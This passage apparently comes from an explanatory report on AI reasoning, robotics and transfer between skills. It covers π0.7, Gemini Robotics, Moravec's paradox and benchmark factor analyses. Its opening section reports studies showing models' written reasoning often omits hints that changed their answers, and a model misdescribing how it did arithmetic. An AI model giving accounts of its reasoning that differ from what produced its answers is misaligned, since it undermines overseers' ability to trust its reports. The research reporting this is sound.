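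The 3SUM result makes it hard to argue that models can only repeat solutions they have seen, since there was no existing solution to repeat. One can still say that Claude combined known ideas, including a method from 1982, but experts who knew those ideas had failed to combine them successfully, and much of human mathematics consists of new combinations.

The criticism that models reason unfaithfully has held up better. Reasoning is unfaithful when the steps a model writes down are not what produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

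Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined the calculations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it had got the answer, it instead described the standard school method of carrying the one. The study also found evidence of planning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often represented a possible rhyme before starting the second line, and suppressing that representation made it write a line with a different ending.

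Unfaithful reasoning can still lead to correct answers. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of an A* search. Transformers trained on steps from different mazes did about as well as those trained on the right ones, so the extra text evidently helped for some reason other than its meaning. These models were tiny, though, and a long proof would be much harder to find if the written steps were unrelated to the problem. Still, a reader cannot assume that a model's reasoning explains its answer, which is one reason to check the answer separately.

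### The neurosymbolic view

Kambhampati's remedy is to have a language model propose plans and a separate program test them against explicit rules. If a plan fails, the program reports the error and the model tries again. This system is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Supporters of the approach, including Gary Marcus, argue that neural networks are good at recognising patterns and suggesting ideas, while symbolic programs are better at exact and reliable inference.

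AI systems that use Lean are neurosymbolic. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, a neural network proposes steps in a Lean proof, while Lean rejects the invalid ones and confirms when the proof is complete. The network learns from the proofs that succeed. AlphaProof and a similar system for geometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that models which write and run code are neurosymbolic too.

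This argument is right about reliability, since nobody could have certified 17 million lines overnight without a symbolic checker. It is less convincing about where the ideas come from. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean. Anthropic formalised the main 3SUM results only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, so the formal proof played no part in finding the algorithm.

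A stronger neurosymbolic claim is that the reasoning system itself must have symbolic machinery built in. A language model that learns to use Lean or write programs is weak evidence for this, just as a mathematician's use of a computer is weak evidence about how the mathematician's brain works.

### Decisions that nobody can check

Proofs and programs suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check them easily. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

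AI systems can make good decisions with incomplete information, at least when the problem has a clear answer or result. In 2019 a poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player games without seeing their cards. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, with a clear result after every hand. Diagnosis is closer to ordinary decisions, because a doctor has to choose which questions and tests are worth their cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises that require these choices. A system built on OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 80% correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 doctors, and spent about 20% less on tests. However, the doctors could not look anything up or consult colleagues, as they normally would in such cases. Each case also had a known diagnosis, so the results don't show how well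 the system would handle questions without a clear answer.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tested models on work that has no single right answer. Experts compared the output of models and professionals without knowing which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations and included producing legal documents and engineering designs. By December 2025, the experts preferred GPT-5.2's work or rated it equal to the professionals' in 71% of comparisons. This suggests that reasoning models can also do well on problems that a program cannot check. However, each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while much of the difficulty in a real job is finding out what to do.

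Models did worse when they had to manage something over weeks. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in an office. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures rarely lost money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. The experiment was small, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

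Forecasting tests judgement on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of someone proving the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". By the expected-utility rule, anyone who trusted Claude's figure should have been willing to risk $1,000 to win $1 by betting against a proof, and would have lost the $1,000. Human forecasters were also far off. Shortly before the announcement, those on the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why someone would ask about such a short period, which was a sign that a proof might already exist.

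## Motion and manipulation

Once a cook has decided to break an egg into a saucer, the egg still has to get there in one piece. A robot doing this job may need four kinds of skill:

- Locomotion moves the robot itself, on wheels or legs. The robot crosses the kitchen to the fridge.
- Grasping holds an object so that it neither slips nor breaks. The robot closes its fingers on an egg.
- Dexterous manipulation moves or reshapes an object with fingers or tools. The robot cracks the egg on the saucer and pulls the shell apart.
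- Whole-body control coordinates legs, trunk and arms. The robot crouches to reach a low shelf while holding the fridge door open, without falling over.

Even a simple grasp depends on things that a camera can't see. Two fingers can hold up an egg only if

2 × friction coefficient × force of each finger ≥ weight of the egg

A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger has to press with at least 1 newton. If the shell is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.1, each finger needs 3 newtons. Lifting the egg quickly takes more force, but too much breaks it.

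### Classical control

Classical control starts from equations for the robot's body. For example, an arm that moves in a flat plane might have two segments, each 30 centimetres long. If the upper segment points straight ahead and the elbow bends 90° to the left, the hand is 30 centimetres ahead of the shoulder and 30 to the left. A robot usually has to solve the reverse problem, called inverse kinematics, which is to find the joint angles that put the hand in a given position. This example has two solutions, because the hand would reach the same point if the upper segment pointed left and the elbow bent 90° to the right.

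A controller then drives each joint to its target angle. A common type, the PD controller, uses this rule:

motor force = a × (target angle − current angle) − b × speed

If a is 2 and b is 0.5, a joint at rest 10° short of its target gets a force of 20. When the joint is 2° short and moving at 12° per second, the force is 4 − 6 = −2, so the motor brakes. The computer repeats this calculation many times a second.

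These methods work very well when engineers know where everything is, as on a production line where arms weld identical car bodies. Boston Dynamics got its humanoid robot Atlas to do a backflip in 2017, largely by using such methods to calculate how the body would move and what forces the motors should apply. Handling a crumpled shirt is much harder because the shirt can take countless shapes, and engineers can't specify in advance where to grip each one.

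### How a robot model chooses its movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from examples how to turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Most VLAs start from a trained vision-language model, which can already recognise a shirt or a fridge. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe such a model in detail. The American start-up Physical Intelligence released it in April 2026, and it works like this:

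1. Input. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, together with the angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
2. Interpretation. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights, based on Google's Gemma 3, converts the input into vectors.
3. Movement. A smaller transformer, the action expert, has 860 million weights. It draws on these vectors to produce a chunk of 50 commands, each of which gives a target for every joint.
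4. Execution. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a newer chunk. PD controllers turn the targets into motor forces.

Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so the model produces a new chunk two or three times a second. Each chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to calculate, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The researchers therefore simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training, so that each new chunk would continue smoothly from the old one.

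The action expert has to learn from demonstrations in which people do the same task in different ways. Suppose the two-segment arm reaches its target with the elbow bent 90° to the left in half the demonstrations and 90° to the right in the other half. A network trained only to minimise its average squared error would predict the average, an elbow angle of 0°. The arm would be straight, and the hand would miss the target by about 18 centimetres.

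Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers. In training, the computer mixes a random number with a demonstrated action:

mixture = (1 − t) × random number + t × demonstrated action

Here t is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict the demonstrated action minus the random number. This difference is the direction from noise to a sensible movement. To generate a movement, the model starts with a new random number and follows the predicted direction in small steps (five in π0.7).

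In this example, a left bend is +90°, a right bend is −90°, and the random numbers have an average of 0° and a standard deviation of 90°. An ideal network would move a starting value of 45° to 36°, 30°, 30°, 54° and finally 90°. A starting value of −45° would end at −90°. The early steps move towards 0°, the average of the two solutions, because the starting value contains no information about which way to bend, but the later steps settle on one solution. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, also turns noise into a result step by step, and many robot models use it instead of flow matching.

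### Demonstration, simulation and practice

Language model developers could start with text that people had already written. No comparable archive of robots' joint angles existed, so robotics companies have to produce most of their own data.

The most direct way to collect training data for robots is teleoperation. A person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a smaller copy of its arms, while a computer records the images and joint angles. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. Videos of people doing chores are easier to collect and can supply some of the missing data, but they don't include motor commands.

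In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and fall over without damage. Simulated friction, motors and materials never quite match the real ones, so researchers vary these properties at random during training, in the hope that the real values will fall within the range. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. A conventional program calculated which faces to turn. The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on average scrambles and 20% on the hardest ones. Simulation works better for walking, because engineers know the robot's body precisely and its feet touch little except the ground.

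Robots can also improve by reinforcement learning in the real world. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a method for this called Recap. One network estimates how well an attempt is going at each moment. An action gets a positive label if it improves that estimate by more than expected, and a negative label otherwise. The robot model trains on both kinds of action, but in use it always receives the positive label as input.

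π0.7 applies the same idea to all its data, including failures. Each recording can have a label for how long it took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a note of any mistakes. In use, the prompt asks for top quality, no mistakes and a shorter time than about 85% of the recordings of that task. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while models without labels could get worse. This matters because robot data is too expensive to throw away. It also allowed one π0.7 model to match separate models that the company had trained with Recap to fold laundry, build boxes and make espresso.

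### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a small, light robot with two arms. Ai and colleagues then tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and hard to control precisely. The company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry.

For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice.

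| | Share of the scoring points | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| Teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

π0.7 could not simply repeat the movements from its training. People operating the small robot tend to approach the cloth with the gripper tilted. On the UR5e, the model gripped it from directly above, which suits the way those arms sit beside the table.

The result is impressive, but π0.7 was compared with people controlling an awkward machine for the first time. The same people could surely fold a shirt almost every time with their own hands, and would probably get better at using the UR5e within an hour. π0.7 also relied on a 14-billion-weight image model, which generated pictures of what the shirt should look like a few seconds later. Researchers had to supply such intermediate images for V-JEPA 2, so generating them automatically is itself an advance.

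### Did the robot learn to use an air fryer or remember it?

Physical Intelligence's most discussed test was to have a robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot had to open the fryer, pick up the potato, place it in the basket and close the fryer. The company's paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot received only the overall instruction, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task but didn't finish.

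The robot did much better when a person coached it with one command at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second network to give the commands, so nobody had to demonstrate the movements. On the tasks taught this way, the robot did about as well as it had with the human coach.

It is unclear whether this is compositional generalisation or whether π0.7 had seen something very similar before. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket in or moved it aside, and some relevant recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. It called these "quite different" from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this description. In one DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer drawer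 and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task.

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data, they can't be certain which tasks are new. They suggest that recombining, or "remixing", familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalisation anyway. That is a fair definition, but it applies only if the model does the recombining, and in the coached attempts a person chose the steps and their order. The model carried out each step with an unfamiliar object and a different robot. This is still useful, because most people could coach a robot even though few could program one.

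Other experiments in the paper are better evidence of recombination. In the training data, robots clearing tables always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. The researchers asked for the opposite, so a model that only recalled the task would have put everything in the wrong bin. π0.7 did far better at this than the company's earlier models. A version trained without the most varied fifth of the robot data also did worse at new short tasks than one trained without a random fifth, which suggests that the model draws on a wide range of other tasks. Overall, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, and in 60% to 80% at new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

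### When the instruction is unfamiliar

Many VLAs do much worse than π0.7 when the wording or the scene changes. Two studies from 2025 altered LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which the leading models succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Xueyang Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates could fall to zero. Models still made the usual grasping movement when the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object or the instruction with gibberish. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei and colleagues found that modest changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different posture, could reduce success rates from 95% to below 30%.

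These models had ignored the instruction because they could predict the movement from the picture alone. For example, this is possible if a training scene with a bowl and a plate always comes with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate. Trouble with instructions also occurs outside simulation. π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, never lifted an object when Zholus and colleagues told it to.

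The LIBERO results are stronger evidence about narrow training than about VLAs in general, because developers usually train a model further on the benchmark's own small set of tasks before testing it. π0.7 learned from far more varied data and could follow instructions such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. But a high score on familiar instructions is not enough to show that a robot understands them. Testers can check this simply by giving the robot a different instruction in the same scene.

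### Gemini Robotics in the laboratory and the factory

Google DeepMind's robot models control a wider range of bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, the company's first to control an entire humanoid. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, the robot Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps and places it in the bin. Its five-fingered hands have 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

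Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of an earlier model, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50% to 65% counts as 30%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some individual results:

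| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The relative improvement on the mug task is 159%, and the other two tasks started from zero, so these gains are much larger than the typical one. The examples also show that the model's performance is uneven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", but the model can need two attempts to sweep up rubbish, which few adults do.

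Google also tried the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a separate model kept track of the job. The success rate was 96%, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line was moving.

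The precision of the 96% figure depends on the number of trials. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded 2,400 times out of 2,500, the range would be about 95% to 97%. It also matters what counts as a success. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). And a robot that takes a minute per bracket may be too slow to be useful, whatever its success rate. The trial shows that a general robot model can do a real factory job, but it's too early to tell whether it can do it well enough to be worth paying for.

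### Moravec's paradox

Ten days after Google announced that its robot could sweep rubbish into a dustpan about half the time, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is an extreme example of a pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. As *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* recounts, computers could already do well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests, but a one-year-old child was better at perceiving things and moving around. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarised the pattern as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". It is now known as Moravec's paradox.

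The paradox also applies within robotics. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) describes a December 2025 conference where speakers warned against being dazzled by acrobatics, since many robots that could do a backflip still had trouble with stairs or a glass of water. A robot can perfect a backflip in simulation because a backflip on a flat floor is nearly the same every time and involves no other objects, whereas every glass and staircase is a little different. Michael Posa of the University of Pennsylvania wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity.

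Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while abstract thought is recent. Moving therefore feels easy to us, although it takes a great deal of computation, and we can't explain how we do it. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares this to telling someone how to play the violin, where the student still has to practise however good the instructions are.

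The long evolution of motor skills explains why we misjudge which tasks are hard, and why programmers couldn't write those skills down. But evolution cannot be the whole reason robots still lag behind, because sight is also ancient, and computer vision improved enormously once developers had millions of labelled photographs. This suggests a second explanation, that robot data is scarce. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from far more internet video than robot data. The two explanations fit together if evolution gave people what Chollet calls priors, which robots have to replace with experience.

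A third explanation is that physical work requires reliability. An AI system looking for a proof can fail thousands of times, as long as a checker can recognise an attempt that works, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a chore has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% per step, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that real use exposes weaknesses in robustness and speed that benchmarks miss.

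The need for reliability helps explain why so few homes have a robot that does the housework, but not why a robot would fail at a task half the time under test conditions. Lack of data is a more convincing reason for those failures. Another factor is that robotics has attracted fewer people and less investment than AI research.

### The Robot Olympics

If data is the main obstacle, robots should be able to learn many "easy" tasks quickly once someone collects the right recordings. The roboticist Benjie Holson unintentionally created a good test of this in September 2025, when he set 15 household challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Holson expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He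 built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

The company trained its existing model further on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. It won gold in three categories and silver in the other two. The robot could not attempt the gold task in laundry because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. It peeled an orange, but only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

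Holson chose some of the tasks because they seemed to require a sense of touch or a hand with many fingers, but the robots used only cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson: "I was wrong on all those counts."

The most informative result is a comparison. The company gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned from robots:

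| | Tasks completed | Average progress through a task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model | 52% of attempts | 72% |
| Vision-language model | None | 9% |

The robot model could learn the new tasks because it had already practised gripping, pulling and wiping on many others. Recognising a sock and having a few hours of demonstrations were evidently not enough on their own. The result supports the data explanation, though it comes from a company that promotes general robot models.

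It also weakens the paradox as a prediction, since robots can learn at least some easy-looking tasks with hours of data and ordinary hardware. But a robot that succeeds half the time after practising a specific task is still far behind an adult, who can use an unfamiliar key at the first attempt. Holson has since published a second set of challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. To win silver for taking out the rubbish, a robot has to pull the bag from the bin, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, put it in a larger bin outside and pull that bin to the kerb. π0.7 can change a bin bag in a kitchen, but its robots move on wheels and the challenge includes steps.

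## Whether skill in one area carries over to another

The Robot Olympics showed that practice at some household tasks helps a robot learn others. Whether skill also carries over between areas, such as from reading to seeing or from seeing to moving, is harder to establish. People often confuse two claims about it:

- Correlation: AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.
- Transfer: training a system on one thing makes it better at another.

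Suppose three companies each sell a kitchen assistant that contains two neural networks. One recognises food in photographs and the other plans menus, and they share no weights or training data.

| Company | Budget | Recognising food | Planning menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 50% | 40% |
| B | $10 million | 70% | 60% |
| C | $100 million | 90% | 80% |

The two scores are perfectly correlated because a richer company can afford better versions of both networks. But skill doesn't transfer between the networks, since training one cannot change the other. To test for transfer, a company would have to train two copies of a menu planner in the same way, except that one also learns from food photographs, and then compare their menus.

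### A general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to summarise such patterns. It looks for a small number of unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. With a single factor, the equation is

score on a test = loading × general factor + remainder

If the scores and the factor all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variance, or differences between test-takers, that the factor explains on that test. If the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading, mathematics and coding should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the factor explains (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 65% of the total variance across the three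 tests.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a similar result for 591 language models. Their 12 tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, history and medicine, and scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. In people, the general factor typically explains only 40% to 50% of the variance.

Later studies found an even stronger factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models released up to 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a leaderboard from July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor.

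| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found that three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which suggests that improving one ability can weaken another. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the scores rather poorly.

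The strength of a general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Krakauer's five tests cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used a broader set of tests, including video and computer use, and its largest component explained only about half the variance.

None of these studies includes a robot task, and most include few or no images. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability. Zhu left the only test with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes mainly from language, knowledge, mathematics and coding, and doesn't show whether a system that reasons well would also be good at physical tasks such as washing dishes.

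### Is the general factor just size?

Larger networks with more training do better at almost everything, so the general factor might simply reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of weights.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this explanation on 19 language tasks by predicting each score from the model's size and measuring how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for these differences. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but a model that does better than others of its size on one task still tends to do better on many others. Two models with the same number of weights may also have learned from very different amounts of text, which this measure of size doesn't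 capture.

Kearns also proposes a statistical model that accounts for size. It replaces a dominant factor, which had explained 72% of the variance the tasks share, with two factors that explain 41% and 36%. But a version that ignores size gives almost the same split if it rescales the scores in the same way, so the rescaling seems to matter more here than the adjustment for size.

Developers of the newest models rarely publish their size, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In Krakauer's data, this lowered the share of variance that the factor explained from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, it lowered the factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero. For the models whose training computation Zhu knew, adjusting for that as well did not weaken the factor further. Release date reflects better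 data and methods as well as larger networks, so adjusting for it also removes the effect of real progress.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. In the period when reasoning models arrived, this factor explained only 64% of the variance in scores on four tests. But that figure comes from four models, and Zhu found a strong general factor in a much larger sample from 2026.

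Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If ours is contingent, developers can still build very capable systems, but they have to work on each improvement separately.

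Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models at the time. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Claude later improved at mathematics, and Alpöge used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on mathematics and how much carried over from other training.

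Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. It points out that including models released years apart pushes such correlations up, because those models differ on almost any task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability but acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what they can do.

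### Early tests of transfer with Gato and RT-2

DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, was an early attempt to cover several areas of AI with one network. A single transformer with 1.2 billion weights learned 604 tasks, including captioning photographs, playing video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. This breadth doesn't by itself show that skill carries over between areas, because a network can learn many tasks without getting better at one by learning another.

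To test for transfer, the researchers held back four tasks from training and compared how well differently trained versions of Gato learned them. Training on all the other data helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game *Boxing*. The researchers suspected this was because the game's images looked too different from the rest of the data.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, gave clearer evidence of transfer from vision and language to action. The researchers started with a vision-language model trained on web data and wrote robot movements as sequences of tokens, so the model could produce a movement in the same way as a sentence. A version with 5 billion weights succeeded in 42% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A version with the same design and robot data but no web training succeeded in only 9%, which is good evidence that the web training helped.

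RT-2 could also follow instructions such as moving a can to a photograph of a particular celebrity, although the robot data contained nothing about celebrities. Training on web data helped it choose where to move the can, but it had to learn all its movements, such as picking up the can, from the robot data.

### Does reading teach a model to see?

A language model that has never processed an image may still have learned from text that eggs are oval and that cartons hold twelve of them. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han, Shengbang Tong and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps when a model is later trained on images. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to a vision network, and trained them further with images. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, varying one factor at a time.

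Training on more code, mathematics and academic text made the models better at visual reasoning. Perception benefited from a broad range of text but depended more on the vision network and the training with images. Descriptions of the visual world also helped, though a small amount of them gave most of the benefit. In the kitchen photograph, training on text would therefore help a model more with working out that five eggs are missing than with seeing that there are seven.

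*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models on text and visual data together from the start. The two kinds of data complemented each other, but vision needed much more data than language. This is further evidence of transfer, but it also suggests that text cannot replace images.

### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people might make up for some of the shortage of robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested this at Physical Intelligence in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). People did household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked their hands and converted the motion into the format the company uses for robot gripper movements. This produced 14 hours of data for four tasks.

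The researchers then trained two versions of the company's π0.5 model on the same robot recordings of similar tasks, but only one also learned from the human videos. Each test involved something that appeared only in the videos, such as a new home or a new rule.

| Test | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy the top of a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
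| Clear a table with new kinds of objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into cartons by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the easiest to interpret. The robot could already put eggs into cartons, but without the videos it placed them at random. The people in the videos showed it that different colours belong in different cartons.

The videos helped only when the model had already learned from a wide range of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety in the company's data for the robots used in the tests. At 0% and 25%, the videos did not help. For the dresser, they did not help at 50% either and may have done harm. They clearly helped from 75%, and helped most when the pretraining also included many other kinds of robots. More varied robot data alone did not teach the robot to sort eggs, because none of that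 data contained the sorting rule.

Training on the videos affected movement as well as planning. In the spice-rack and dresser tests, one stage of the system chose the next step and another carried it out. When only the first stage was trained on the videos, the second misinterpreted the first's commands. For example, if the command was to pick up a spice bottle, it might pick up one already on the tray.

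People recorded the videos for this purpose and kept their hands in view. For the tests in new homes, they filmed in the home where the robot would work. The results therefore do not show that a robot can learn any chore from any video. The videos were nearly as useful as new recordings from the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks, but the robot's own recordings were clearly better for clearing tables. The videos were more like recordings from a different robot, which also helped, but less than the robot's own. Transfer between robot bodies also allowed π0.7 to fold shirts with unfamiliar arms.

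How well a skill carries over also depends on how similar the training is to the task. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) varied what a model learned to predict from human videos and kept the later robot training the same. Predicting movements worked better than predicting the video when the later task described movements in the same format, but worse when the format differed. Video prediction may carry over better to a new format because the effect of a movement looks similar however the movement is described.

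### Do better vision-language models make better robot controllers?

If skill at vision and language carries over to controlling robots, one might expect the best vision-language model to make the best robot controller. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned 24 vision-language models, some of them variants of each other, into robot controllers using the same method, which added less than 1% new weights to each. They tested the controllers in three simulated environments.

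Starting from a vision-language model, which is already trained on images and text, consistently led to better robot control than starting from scratch, as it had for RT-2. But a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it controlled a robot. Kosmos-2, a model from 2023, did better in some environments than Qwen2.5-VL, which scores much higher on general tests.

The researchers also trained models on seven skills that seem useful for robots, such as pointing at objects and estimating depth, but getting better at these skills did not reliably improve control either. The main weakness was in the vision part of the models. Controllers did much worse when the researchers kept this part fixed during robot training, while keeping the language part fixed mattered less. Training the vision part on robot movements beforehand helped consistently, even when it then stayed fixed.

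One likely reason is that describing a picture and acting on it require different details. A caption for a picture of a mug only needs the word "mug", while a robot picking it up needs the handle's position to within a few millimetres. However, the controllers received a single small image and no information about the robot's joints, and the researchers ran no tests on real robots. Most of the models had at most 10 billion weights, so larger ones might transfer better. Still, the result agrees with the Robot Olympics, where an ordinary vision-language model completed none of the tasks after receiving the same extra training as Physical Intelligence's robot model.

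### When new training damages old skills

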